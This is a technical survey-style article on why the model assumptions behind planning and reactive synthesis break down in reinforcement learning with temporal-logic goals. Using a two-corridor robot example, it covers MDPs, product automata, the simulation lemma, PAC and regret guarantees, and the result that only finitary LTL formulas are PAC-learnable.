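# Known-model assumptions of planning and synthesis that fail in reinforcement learning

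## The model a planner is given and the samples a learner has

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means computing a course of action that takes a system from its present state to a desired one. Reactive synthesis, a related field that grew out of program verification, constructs controllers for systems that continually respond to their environment, and proves that each controller meets its specification. Both start from a complete model of the environment, which reinforcement learning (RL) lacks. An RL agent instead acts, observes the outcome and adjusts its behaviour.

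Since about 2014, researchers have given RL agents the kind of logical goals used in synthesis, largely because numerical rewards are hard to design well. The algorithms carry over to RL more easily than the proofs, which rely on particular facts about the model. When a learner lacks one of those facts, the guarantee may weaken slightly or fail entirely, depending on which fact is missing and where the proof uses it.

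Classical planning makes the strictest assumptions about the model. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists them: the environment has finitely many states, the planner has full information about the initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, only the agent's actions change anything, and a plan either achieves the goal or fails. Its example is a person at home behind a locked door. Three yes-or-no facts (inside or out, keys in hand or not, door locked or not) make eight states, and a search through the graph of states finds a plan: get the keys, open the door, leave. Because there are finitely many states, an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. With a richer notation that permits infinitely many states, the search can run forever on a problem with no solution.

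### Markov decision processes and temporal goals

Synthesis and RL mostly use a model in which an action can have several outcomes, because real robots slip and doors jam. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Earlier states and actions do not affect this probability.

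A robot stands at a junction between two corridors. The short corridor leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1. The long corridor ends in a door that rarely opens, so each try brings the robot to the goal with a small probability q and otherwise leaves it at the junction. This MDP has three states (junction, goal, trap) and two actions (short, long), and a robot that enters the goal or the trap stays there. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with a similar MDP.

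The transition graph of an MDP shows which transitions have non-zero probability, but not the probabilities themselves. For the robot, q = 0.01 and q = 0.5 give the same graph, but q = 0 removes the arrow from the junction through the long corridor to the goal.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the history so far. "Always take the long corridor" needs no memory, while "try the long corridor fifty times, then take the short one" needs a counter. Together, the MDP and a policy determine a probability distribution over runs, which are infinite sequences of states and actions.

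A specification is a formal statement of which runs count as success. It is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. A labelling function L maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions true in it. For the robot, one proposition g ("at the goal") is enough, with L(goal) = {g} and no label for the junction or the trap. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the labelling function as a classifier, and in a physical system it often is one.

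Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with operators about time: X a (a holds at the next step), G a (a always holds), F a (a eventually holds) and a U b (a holds until b does, and b does at some point). Yang and colleagues write three standard control problems in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car up a mountain is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up. The robot's specification is F g. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under it meets the specification, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

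An LTL formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps, known in advance, is enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. Examples are a ∧ X a, which requires a to hold at the first two steps, and "reach the goal within ten steps". The formula F g, which requires a run to reach the goal eventually, is not finitary, because no matter how long a run has gone without reaching the goal, it may still do so later.

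Many specifications need memory. Suppose a robot must visit location t and then return to its starting point. Halfway along the route, its position alone does not determine which way it should go, because that depends on whether it has already visited t. An automaton can supply this memory. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels along a run and changes state accordingly. A Büchi automaton, the common kind for infinite runs, accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For F g, two states are enough. The automaton moves from "waiting" to the accepting state "done" when it reads g, and stays there. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula (F G up is the usual counterexample), so tools use automata with a more elaborate acceptance condition or ones that make a limited number of guesses.

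The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, m) of an environment state and an automaton state. From (s, m), action a leads to (s′, m′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from m to m′ on reading L(s), and 0 otherwise. The robot's product has six states, and a run can reach four of them: (junction, waiting), (trap, waiting), (goal, waiting) and (goal, done), which comes one step after (goal, waiting). A memoryless policy on the product is a policy on the original MDP that uses the automaton as its memory.

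### Synthesis on a known MDP

Once the product is built, the remaining steps are to find the accepting end components and then maximise the probability of reaching one, as *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) summarises them.

An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can stay forever while visiting all of the states. Inside an end component, some policy visits every state and uses every action infinitely often with probability 1. Under any policy, a run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. Long-run behaviour therefore depends on which end component the run settles in. With a Büchi automaton, an end component is good for the controller if it contains an accepting state. To find the largest end components, an algorithm splits the graph into parts whose states can all reach one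 another, deletes every action that might leave its part, and repeats until nothing changes.

That procedure uses only whether each transition probability is zero or non-zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same distinction for every specification that automata of this kind can express. The set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on the transition graph, and the exact probabilities affect only the chance of reaching that set.

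Computing this chance is the last step. Write V(s) for the best achievable probability from state s. V is 1 in the accepting end components, and elsewhere

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

The right answer is the smallest solution of these equations. Value iteration finds it by starting from 0 outside the accepting components and applying the equations repeatedly. Linear programming finds it in polynomial time.

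For the robot with q = 0.01, the product has an accepting end component at (goal, done) and a useless one at (trap, waiting). The equation at the junction is

V = max(0.9, 0.01 + 0.99 · V),

and its smallest solution is V = 1. Value iteration jumps from 0 to 0.9, creeps to 0.901 and then to 0.90199, and closes one per cent of the remaining gap in each round. A planner that has this model chooses the long corridor, which succeeds with probability 1. It takes a hundred tries on average, but F g sets no deadline, so the waiting costs nothing.

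When q = 0, the robot can stay at the junction forever by choosing "long", so the junction and that action form an end component, which contains no accepting state. The equation becomes V = max(0.9, V), which every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies. The smallest, 0.9, is correct. Even with that value, the two actions tie, because trying the long corridor returns the robot to a junction worth 0.9. A policy that always breaks the tie in favor of "long" tries the door forever and succeeds with probability 0. Palasamudram and colleagues deal with this by shrinking each end component to a single state and, if it contains no goal, giving the value 0 to every action that stays inside.

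The long corridor therefore has value 1 for every positive q and 0 at q = 0. A policy with a counter can hedge by trying the long corridor n times and then taking the short one. It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 · (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at least 0.9 and is about 0.963 for q = 0.01 and n = 100. For any fixed n, though, a small enough positive q keeps this probability close to 0.9, while the optimum is 1.

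Each assumption about the model enters this computation at a definite place.

- Known transitions enter twice. The search for end components needs to know whether q is zero, and the equations need the size of each probability. Here the graph matters far more than the sizes: replacing 0.01 with 0.5 changes neither the best policy nor its value.
- Finite symbolic states are the reason that V appears on both sides of the junction's equation. A failed try returns the robot to exactly the same state. If the state were a continuous position reading, the robot might never come back to the same value, and the list of equations would have no end.
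- Exact propositions decide which end components are accepting. If the label g were also true in the trap, (trap, done) would be a second accepting component, and the same arithmetic would rate the short corridor at 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.
- Exhaustive search stands behind the word "max" and behind the claim that no arrow leaves an end component. Two actions are easy to enumerate. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which loading alone accounts for 45 million possible actions.

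Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used PRISM and Storm, carry out this kind of analysis. They usually hold the whole state space in memory and apply a numerical algorithm to it, as Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, a report on a comparison of such tools.

Reactive synthesis often replaces chance with an opponent and solves the resulting game backwards from the target. The computation starts with the set of target states. It then repeatedly adds every state where it is the controller's turn and at least one move leads into the set, and every state where it is the opponent's turn and all moves lead into the set, until there are no more states to add. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) gives the construction in this form. The final set, called the attractor, contains exactly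 the states from which the controller can force a visit to the target, and according to *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) it can be computed in time linear in the number of edges in the graph. If an opponent decides what happens in the robot's corridors, it can send the robot into the trap from the short corridor and keep the door of the long one shut, so the attractor does not include the junction. The possible moves are the same as in the MDP with q = 0.01, where chance let the robot through with probability 1. Because the construction checks all of the opponent's moves in the model, a strategy that wins in the model may lose in practice if the model omits one of those moves.

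### Steps, resets and generative models

In the usual RL setting, which Jothimurugan and colleagues describe, the learner knows the set of states, the set of actions and the distribution of initial states, but not the transition function. Instead, it has a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself. The simulator's "step" operation performs an action and returns a next state sampled from the true transition probabilities, and its "reset" operation puts the system back in an initial state.

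The learner still has the specification and its automaton. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) points out that the learner can therefore sample the product MDP without constructing it, by updating the automaton's state from the labels after each step and pairing it with the environment's state. As long as the labels are correct, only P is unknown.

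How fast a learner can fill the gap depends on where it may take its samples. In the most restrictive case, it can only take one step at a time and never reset, so all its samples come from one endless run. This is dangerous for the robot, because one unlucky trip down the short corridor ends the experiment. The best-known algorithms for learning from one endless run assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that this assumption can fail in the product even when it holds in the environment. For example, the automaton for F g has no path from "done" back to "waiting".

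With resets, the learner works in episodes, each starting from an initial state. Most RL algorithms assume this kind of access. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) compares it to learning in the real world, where a learner has to travel to a state before it can gather data there. The same paper describes an intermediate kind of access, called local access, where the learner may also return to any state it has visited. A programmer can provide this in most simulators by saving the simulator's state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers letting the learner start episodes from a fixed distribution of states chosen to help exploration.

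The most permissive common arrangement is a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, including those it has not visited. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the problem of exploration and leaves only the statistical one. Generative models are rare outside software, because they require putting a machine into any chosen state, but they are valuable in proofs. Yang and colleagues treat an RL algorithm with resets as a generative-model algorithm that queries only the current state or the initial one, so anything they prove impossible with a generative model is also impossible for the RL algorithm. Offline RL is the opposite extreme, in which the learner has a fixed set of past observations and cannot collect more.

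For the two-corridor robot, resets are as good as a generative model, since both of the uncertain actions start at the junction. If the junction were at the far end of a maze, a learner with resets would have to cross the maze before it could try either action, while a learner with a generative model could sample both directly.

### Exact, PAC, regret and asymptotic guarantees

Synthesis on a known MDP returns a policy that is guaranteed to have the highest possible satisfaction probability. Learning from random samples cannot guarantee this after finitely many samples, because they may be unrepresentative, but it can provide one of several weaker guarantees.

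A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee has two user-chosen tolerances, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy has a satisfaction probability within ε of the optimum, after a number of samples that can be computed in advance. That number may depend on the size of the MDP, ε, δ and the specification, but not on the transition probabilities, and this restriction allows a learner to work out when to stop. Yang and colleagues also require the number to be polynomial, whereas Jothimurugan and colleagues allow any function, which makes an impossibility result under their definition stronger. Algorithms with PAC guarantees have long existed for discounted rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a fixed factor. They work because a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in a policy's value. This property fails in the long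 corridor near q = 0, and for unbounded goals such as F g no learner has a PAC guarantee across all MDPs.

Regret measures the cost of learning while it goes on. Majumdar and colleagues define it over K episodes as

R(K) = Σ (v* − vₖ), for k from 1 to K,

where v* is the optimal satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy in episode k. No term exceeds 1, so even a hopeless learner has regret of at most K. The guarantee is that regret grows sublinearly, meaning that R(K)/K tends to 0. The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues has regret of order √K. Leaving constants aside, ten thousand episodes then cost about a hundred in total, an average shortfall of 0.01 per episode.

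An asymptotic guarantee means that the satisfaction probability of the learned policies converges to the optimum, with probability 1, as the number of samples grows without limit. It does not bound how many samples are needed to get close to the optimum. Chen and colleagues write that early RL theory mostly gave guarantees of this type, holding the size of the problem fixed while the data grew, and that this theory offers little guidance when the state space is very large.

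The literature disagrees about how sublinear regret compares with asymptotic convergence. Palasamudram and colleagues call sublinear regret significantly weaker because it permits infinitely many bad policies. For example, a learner that used a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in every other episode, would have regret of at most √K after K episodes. Majumdar and colleagues object that asymptotic results give no information about the quality of the current policy. On the definitions alone, Palasamudram and colleagues are right, since if the policies converge and the learner runs them, the average shortfall also converges to 0. But Majumdar and colleagues prove more than the definition of sublinear regret requires, because they give an explicit bound for each K. To get it, they assume a known positive lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities,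 usually written p_min, which is the kind of fact about the model that a learner was supposed to do without.

### Three grades of loss

When an assumption goes missing, the damage depends on what unlimited data would do about it.

In the mildest case, the learner loses the planner's exact answer but can still get a PAC guarantee by taking more samples. Suppose the robot has a single try, which makes the specification finitary, and both success probabilities are unknown. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, 738 practice tries per corridor are enough, whatever the probabilities are, to put each frequency within 0.05 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Choosing the corridor with the better record is then within 0.1 of optimal with at least 90 per cent confidence.

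A more serious loss leaves only convergence in the limit. This happens with F g when there is no deadline and q is unknown and possibly zero. The learner can keep trying the door during training, and recommend the long corridor if the door has ever opened and the short one otherwise. If q is positive, the door eventually opens with probability 1, and the recommendation is optimal from then on. If q is zero, the recommendation is optimal from the start. The learner therefore converges to the right policy in every case, but nobody can say by when. A run of 300 failures has a probability of about 5 per cent if q = 0.01, 74 per cent if q = 0.001 and 97 per cent if q = 0.0001. When the robot had a single try, the same unknown q meant only that the learner needed samples, so the grade depends on the goal and the mode of access as well as the assumption.

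At the worst grade, no amount of data gives the learner a guarantee. Suppose the learner can tell the robot's two final states apart but must rely on a detector to learn which one is the goal, and the detector fires in both. The long corridor leads to the goal in one possible world and to the trap in another. Both worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the learner cannot determine which world it is in, even after infinitely many runs. With q above zero, the long corridor is worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Only information from outside the samples can distinguish them, such as a report from a person who walks down the corridor and looks.

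## Unknown probabilities when the graph is known or the deadline is fixed

A complete model of an environment consists of a transition graph and the probabilities on its arrows. A learner that lacks only the probabilities is much better off than one that lacks the graph as well. If the goal has a deadline, a learner can get a PAC guarantee without knowing either at the start.

### What the graph settles

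The long corridor succeeds with probability 1 for every positive q, and the same argument works in any finite MDP. Suppose that under a memoryless policy the target stays reachable from every state the run can enter. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, from each of those states, the run reaches the target within |S| steps with probability at least c. If it doesn't, it is still in a state from which the target is reachable, so the same bound applies again. After k such attempts, the probability of not having arrived is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to 0. Different probabilities on the same arrows change c and the waiting time, but not the limit. If the run can enter a state from which the policy never reaches the target, it does so with positive probability, and the probability of success is below 1. Whether a given memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1 therefore depends only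 on which arrows exist.

The probabilities matter where success cannot be made certain, and there they matter gradually. If the short corridor were the only one, mistaking its 0.9 for 0.89 would shift the value by 0.01. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved a general bound that covers MDPs and all LTL goals. If two MDPs have the same graph and their transition probabilities differ by at most d, their optimal satisfaction probabilities differ by at most

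(1 + d/p_min)^(2|S|) − 1,

where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in one of them. The proof writes long-run quantities as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each of degree at most |S| and with no negative coefficients. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + d/p_min, each polynomial changes by at most that factor to the power |S|, and the ratio by at most its square. No finite factor turns zero into a positive number, so the argument fails as soon as the graphs differ. Chatterjee's counterexample is in effect a two-state version of the long corridor, whose value jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q is positive.

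The rate of change depends on p_min. For the robot with q = 0.01, three states and d = 0.001, the bound is 1.1⁶ − 1, or about 0.77, although the optimal value does not change. Chatterjee's theorem guarantees that a policy computed from the wrong probabilities is within 0.1 of optimal only if those probabilities are accurate to about 0.00004.

The bound is loose for this robot, but some dependence on p_min is unavoidable. Suppose there are two long corridors, each with a door that opens with the same small probability q. Behind one door, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.99 and the trap otherwise. Behind the other, these probabilities are reversed. The graph is the same whichever door is better, so the learner cannot tell them apart until one opens. Without a lower bound on q, no number of tries fixed in advance makes it likely that either door will open. Knowing the graph is therefore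 not enough for a PAC guarantee for a goal without a deadline. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, do list it among the kinds of knowledge from which an algorithm can derive a stopping rule for such goals, but how long the algorithm runs before the rule applies still depends on the unknown probabilities.

It is often reasonable to assume that the graph is known. Chatterjee notes that engineers typically know which variables of a system a step may change, and need to estimate only how often each change happens. Ashok and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, and in their version the learner needs only the number of possible successors of each action. The main alternative is to assume a value for p_min, from which a learner can recover the graph with enough samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online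 Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the grey-box assumption as slightly stronger, because it supplies information about every state, but as more realistic in a case such as error rates, where people may know which errors can occur but not how rare the rarest one is.

### From transition errors to value errors

A deadline removes the dependence on p_min. Small errors in the transition probabilities can still add up, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024) notes that a learner may know every probability to within ε but know the value less precisely. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced for discounted rewards in 2002, bounds the resulting error in the value.

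Let e be the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states in a single step. If a door opens with probability 0.010 and the model has 0.011, the share is 0.001. Now run the environment and the model side by side under the same policy. It is possible to draw the two next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. After H steps the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. If H steps are enough to decide the specification, its satisfaction probabilities in the environment and in the model therefore differ by at most

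1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H · e.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the difference is at most 0.095. This bound holds even if the two graphs differ, because a missing arrow of probability 0.001 counts as an error of 0.001.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same expression by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap. Older proofs add a new error at every step, so over enough steps the total misplaced probability exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr also give a two-state example that attains their bound, in which the real system stays in a good state forever but the model leaves it with probability e at each step. For discounted rewards with e = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 9 per cent of the maximum total reward. This is close to the figure for a deadline of 100 steps, because discounting acts as a soft deadline.

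*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that error growth proportional to H is the best one can hope for in general when learning from single transitions. Practitioners often report that errors in learned models compound much faster. The note suggests that the usual training methods do not make the one-step error small in the sense the lemma requires, so the problem is present before errors accumulate.

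The bound for a fixed policy also limits the loss from optimizing in the wrong model. The truly optimal policy has a value at most H · e lower in the model than in the real environment. The policy that is best in the model does at least as well there, and its value is at most H · e lower in the real environment than in the model. It is therefore within 2H · e of optimal in the real environment.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a sample count. If every estimated transition probability is within α of the truth, then e is at most |S| · α/2, so α = ε/(H|S|) makes the policy ε-optimal. With |A| actions, it is enough to sample each state and action

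n = H² |S|² · ln(2|S|²|A|/δ) / (2ε²)

times. No transition probability appears in the formula, which is exactly what a PAC guarantee demands. The count is very pessimistic, though. For the robot with H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 30 million samples for each state and action. It also takes for granted that the learner can collect samples everywhere, as it can with a generative model.

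### Fu and Topcu's algorithm

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives the first PAC algorithm for LTL goals, which applies this argument to specifications without a deadline. The learner receives the states, the actions, the labelling function, an automaton for the specification, ε, δ and a number T that replaces the missing deadline. T is an upper bound on the optimal policy's "ε-state value mixing time", the number of steps after which, from every state, the chance of having reached an accepting end component is within ε of the chance of ever reaching one. For the robot with ε = 0.05, the mixing time is about 300 steps if q = 0.01 and about 30,000 if q = 0.0001.

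The algorithm adapts R-MAX, an earlier method for learning from rewards. It treats a state as known once it has enough observations of every action there. From the known states it builds a partial product MDP, in which one extra state stands for everything still unknown and counts as a success. It then follows the policy that is best over T steps in this partial model, which leads either to an accepting end component or to unexplored states. Fu and Topcu prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, either the policy's T-step value in the real product is within α of the best possible, or the policy visits an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α. The algorithm recomputes the policy only when a new state becomes known, so at most |S| times, and it returns its final policy when no unknown states remain.

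By then each estimated transition probability should be within ε/(|S|T) of its true value. By the simulation argument, the returned policy is within 2ε of the best T-step value, and cutting the run off at T adds another ε of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's T-step value is therefore within 3ε of the optimal satisfaction probability after a number of steps polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A larger automaton lengthens the computation but does not increase the number of samples, because the automaton's transitions are deterministic and the learner already knows them.

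Later papers disagree about what this result assumes. Perez and colleagues and Jothimurugan and colleagues both write that it requires the transition graph. Yang and colleagues write that it requires the time the MDP takes to reach a steady state. Ashok and colleagues list the mixing time, the number of states, the ability to restart from states other than the initial one, and enough visits to every state before the algorithm returns anything. The algorithm's inputs support the accounts by Yang's and Ashok's groups, because they include the mixing time T but not the graph, and the estimated transition function starts at zero everywhere. The "finite time horizon" in Fu and Topcu's abstract is also T, and the specification itself may be unbounded.

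Fu and Topcu's proof depends on the graph because their simulation lemma is stated only for models that share one. They write that once all states are known, the structure "must have been identified", but finitely many samples cannot ensure that. Their test for whether a transition is known relies on the estimated variance of its probability, and this estimate is zero for a transition that has never occurred. They note that an action that has always returned the system to the same state may have an exit not yet observed. Their remedy, an occasional restart from a random state, keeps the learner from getting stuck but does not reveal whether the exit exists.

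This gap does little harm for F g, since one visit to the goal satisfies it and missing a transition of tiny probability hardly changes the T-step value. It is serious for goals that require staying somewhere. In an example from Perez and colleagues, the goal is to remain in the initial state forever. Action a always stays, and action b leaves with a tiny probability p. The run starts inside an accepting end component, so T = 1 is a valid input whatever p is. A learner that has never seen b leave will treat both actions as safe, and if it settles on b, its satisfaction probability is 0. Fu and Topcu's guarantee therefore needs T as an input and, for general LTL goals, a correct graph as a premise. Neither is enough alone, because T does not rule out the unseen exit through b and the graph does not distinguish the two rare doors.

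Fu and Topcu suggest that a user who does not know T can start at 1 and keep raising it. T will eventually be large enough, but the procedure gives the user no way to tell when. In their experiments they set T by hand. On an MDP with eight states, with T = 15 and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm needed 274,968 steps to make every state known, although it had found the optimal policy by step 204,468. With a tolerance of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps with a policy that fell short by at most 0.00445, less than a tenth of what the guarantee allowed. On a ten-by-ten grid with four kinds of terrain, where a robot had to keep visiting three regions and avoid obstacles, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 155,089 steps.

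### Why every finitary specification is learnable

For a finitary specification nobody has to guess T, because the formula itself fixes the number of steps that matter. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that every finitary LTL formula is PAC-learnable, with no knowledge of the graph, p_min or any mixing time. (They also prove the converse, that no other LTL formula is.)

Their proof reduces the problem to one that others had already solved. A finitary formula translates into an automaton on finite sequences with no loops except at its final states, and the longest path through it gives the horizon H. The learner pairs this automaton with the environment and receives a reward of 1 on first entering the accepting state, and 0 at every other step. The total reward of a run is then 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so the expected total equals the satisfaction probability.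 No reward can arrive after step H, which leaves an ordinary problem of maximizing reward over H steps. Yang and colleagues hand it to an existing PAC algorithm by Dann and colleagues, which needs on the order of

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| now counts the states of the product.

The size of the product can be a serious problem, since the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Much of this problem comes from using a ready-made algorithm, which treats the product as an unknown MDP and learns the automaton's moves along with the environment's. Fu and Topcu's learner estimates only the environment's probabilities, so the automaton's size does not multiply the number of samples it needs. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a simpler reduction, with a single reward of 1 after H steps if the run has met the specification. This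 reduction is just as faithful, but a learner may go through many runs before it receives any reward.

### The robot with a deadline

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to reach the goal, and the door in the long corridor has stayed shut in all N practice tries. If the door opens with probability q, the chance of N failures is (1 − q)ᴺ. This is below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 3/N, so with 95 per cent confidence q is at most about 3/N. After 3,000 failures, that bound is about 0.001.

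Suppose the learner now models the door as permanently shut. Its graph may be missing the arrow through the long corridor. But the door opens within H steps with probability at most H · q, so the model underestimates any policy's chance of success by at most about 3H/N. With H = 100 and N = 3,000, that is 0.1, or 0.095 without the rounding. The actual loss is smaller because the robot can fall back on the short corridor. If q is 0.001, the best plan is to try the door 99 times and use the last step for the short corridor. This succeeds with probability 0.909, compared with 0.9 for the short corridor alone.

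Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 1.8 million tries to place q within 0.001 of its observed frequency, because it covers the worst case, a probability near one half, where frequencies fluctuate most. An unbroken run of failures is much stronger evidence that q is small, so the number of tries needed then grows only in proportion to H.

The number of failures needed still grows with H. If the robot has 1,000 steps, a door with q = 0.001 opens in time with probability 0.63, and the learner needs 30,000 failures before it can ignore the door with the same loss of 0.1.

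## Why unbounded goals cannot be learned with a finite-sample guarantee

For a goal with a deadline of H steps, a one-step model error of e changes a policy's value by at most H · e. Without a deadline, H is unbounded, so this bound gives no guarantee, and a tiny error can change the value from 0 to 1. Suppose the door in the long corridor opens with probability q but is always shut in the learner's model. The model is wrong by only q in a single transition, yet the policy that always takes the long corridor succeeds with probability 1 in the environment and 0 in the model, even if q is one in a billion.

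*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) pointed out early on that jumps like this are an obstacle to learning. In its example, an agent has to stay in a good state forever (G g) and has two actions, which keep it there with probabilities p₁ and p₂ at each step. If exactly one of these probabilities is 1, only that action achieves the goal. If both are 1, or both are below 1, the choice makes no difference. The right decision can therefore depend on whether a probability is 1 or 0.999999, and no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to find out. Littman and colleagues concluded that LTL is "too unforgiving" for learning and proposed a variant whose operators expire at random.

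A jump in one policy's value does not by itself make learning impossible, because another policy might do tolerably well on both sides of the jump. For the two-corridor robot, let y be the probability that a policy keeps trying the long corridor forever if the door never opens. When q = 0, the policy succeeds with probability 0.9 · (1 − y), which is 0.9 · y below the optimum. When q is positive but tiny, it succeeds with probability close to 0.9 + 0.1 · y, which is about 0.1 · (1 − y) below the optimum. The larger of these two losses is smallest at y = 0.1, where both are about 0.09. A learner can achieve this without any practice runs at the door, but it cannot guarantee a smaller loss after any fixed number of runs.

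A PAC guarantee requires one accuracy that works for every MDP of a given size. Chatterjee's bound for MDPs with the same graph does not provide one, because the accuracy it requires depends on p_min and becomes ever finer as q approaches 0.

### Two doors and a rare transition

Yang and colleagues formalized the observation by proving that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. The harder direction is showing that non-finitary formulas are not PAC-learnable. That proof starts from a pair of MDPs in which hedging performs much worse than in the two-corridor example.

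The pair is a simpler version of the two rare doors described earlier. Each push opens the chosen door with probability p. In world 1, the goal is behind the left door and a trap is behind the right one. In world 2, the goal and the trap are swapped. The robot has to reach the goal eventually. In either world, a robot that always pushes the correct door succeeds with probability 1.

For any policy, the success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1. This is because a door opens sooner or later, whatever the robot does, and what happens before then has the same probability in both worlds. If the robot was pushing the left door when it opened, it succeeds in world 1 and fails in world 2, and the reverse holds for the right door. The optimum is 1 in both worlds, so no policy can be within ε of optimal in both if ε is below one half.

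Now consider what the learner knows after N samples. If neither door has opened, its data are equally likely in the two worlds, so it chooses its policy in the same way in both. Its chances of choosing a near-optimal policy in world 1 and in world 2 then add up to at most 1, and in at least one of the worlds the chance is no better than one half. The probability that no door opens in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the two worlds, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½ · (1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives

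N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p = 0.000001. For any δ below one half, the bound grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Neither the tolerance ε nor the size of the MDP appears in this bound. The MDP always has three states and two actions, and the bound is the same for ε = 0.4 as for ε = 0.01. So no formula, polynomial or not, can guarantee enough samples if it depends only on the size of the MDP, the specification, ε and δ. For example, a million samples cannot be enough for every MDP with three states and two actions when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If p is one in a hundred million, both doors stay shut for all million samples 99 per cent of the time, and in one of the worlds the learner fails almost half the time.

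The bound is also tight for these two worlds. A learner that pushes doors N times, and tosses a coin if neither has opened, fails with probability exactly ½ · (1 − p)ᴺ. Its only obstacle is not knowing how small p might be. If it knew p, it could calculate in advance when to stop.

A generative model does not remove this difficulty. Querying it at the junction is equivalent to another push, with the same probability p of revealing anything, and querying it at the goal or in the trap reveals nothing.

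### From "eventually" to every other formula

The same pair of worlds defeats a learner whose objective is to avoid the trap forever, because a run that never reaches the goal ends in the trap with probability 1. Yang and colleagues cover every non-finitary formula by adapting the pair to each one.

The argument uses Manna and Pnueli's classification of LTL formulas. A formula is in the guarantee class if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that is enough to establish this, as with F a. It is in the safety class if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that is enough to establish the violation, as with G a. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so any other formula is outside at least one of them.

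Yang and colleagues show that any formula outside the guarantee class is satisfied by some infinite sequence of labels, no finite part of which is enough to establish that the formula holds. The sequence consists of an opening stretch w_a followed by a loop w_b that repeats forever. After any number of repetitions, the run could still switch to another stretch w_c and then another loop w_d, and violate the formula. They call such a sequence an uncommittable accepting word. For G a, the loop can be a single step where a holds, and the other ending includes a step where a does not hold. For G F a, which requires a to hold infinitely often, the loop can be the same, and in the other ending a never holds again.

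A formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting word, in which repeating the loop forever violates the formula but switching to the other ending satisfies it. For F a, the loop is a step without a, and the other ending includes a step with a. A finitary formula has no uncommittable words, accepting or rejecting, because only the first H steps determine whether it is satisfied.

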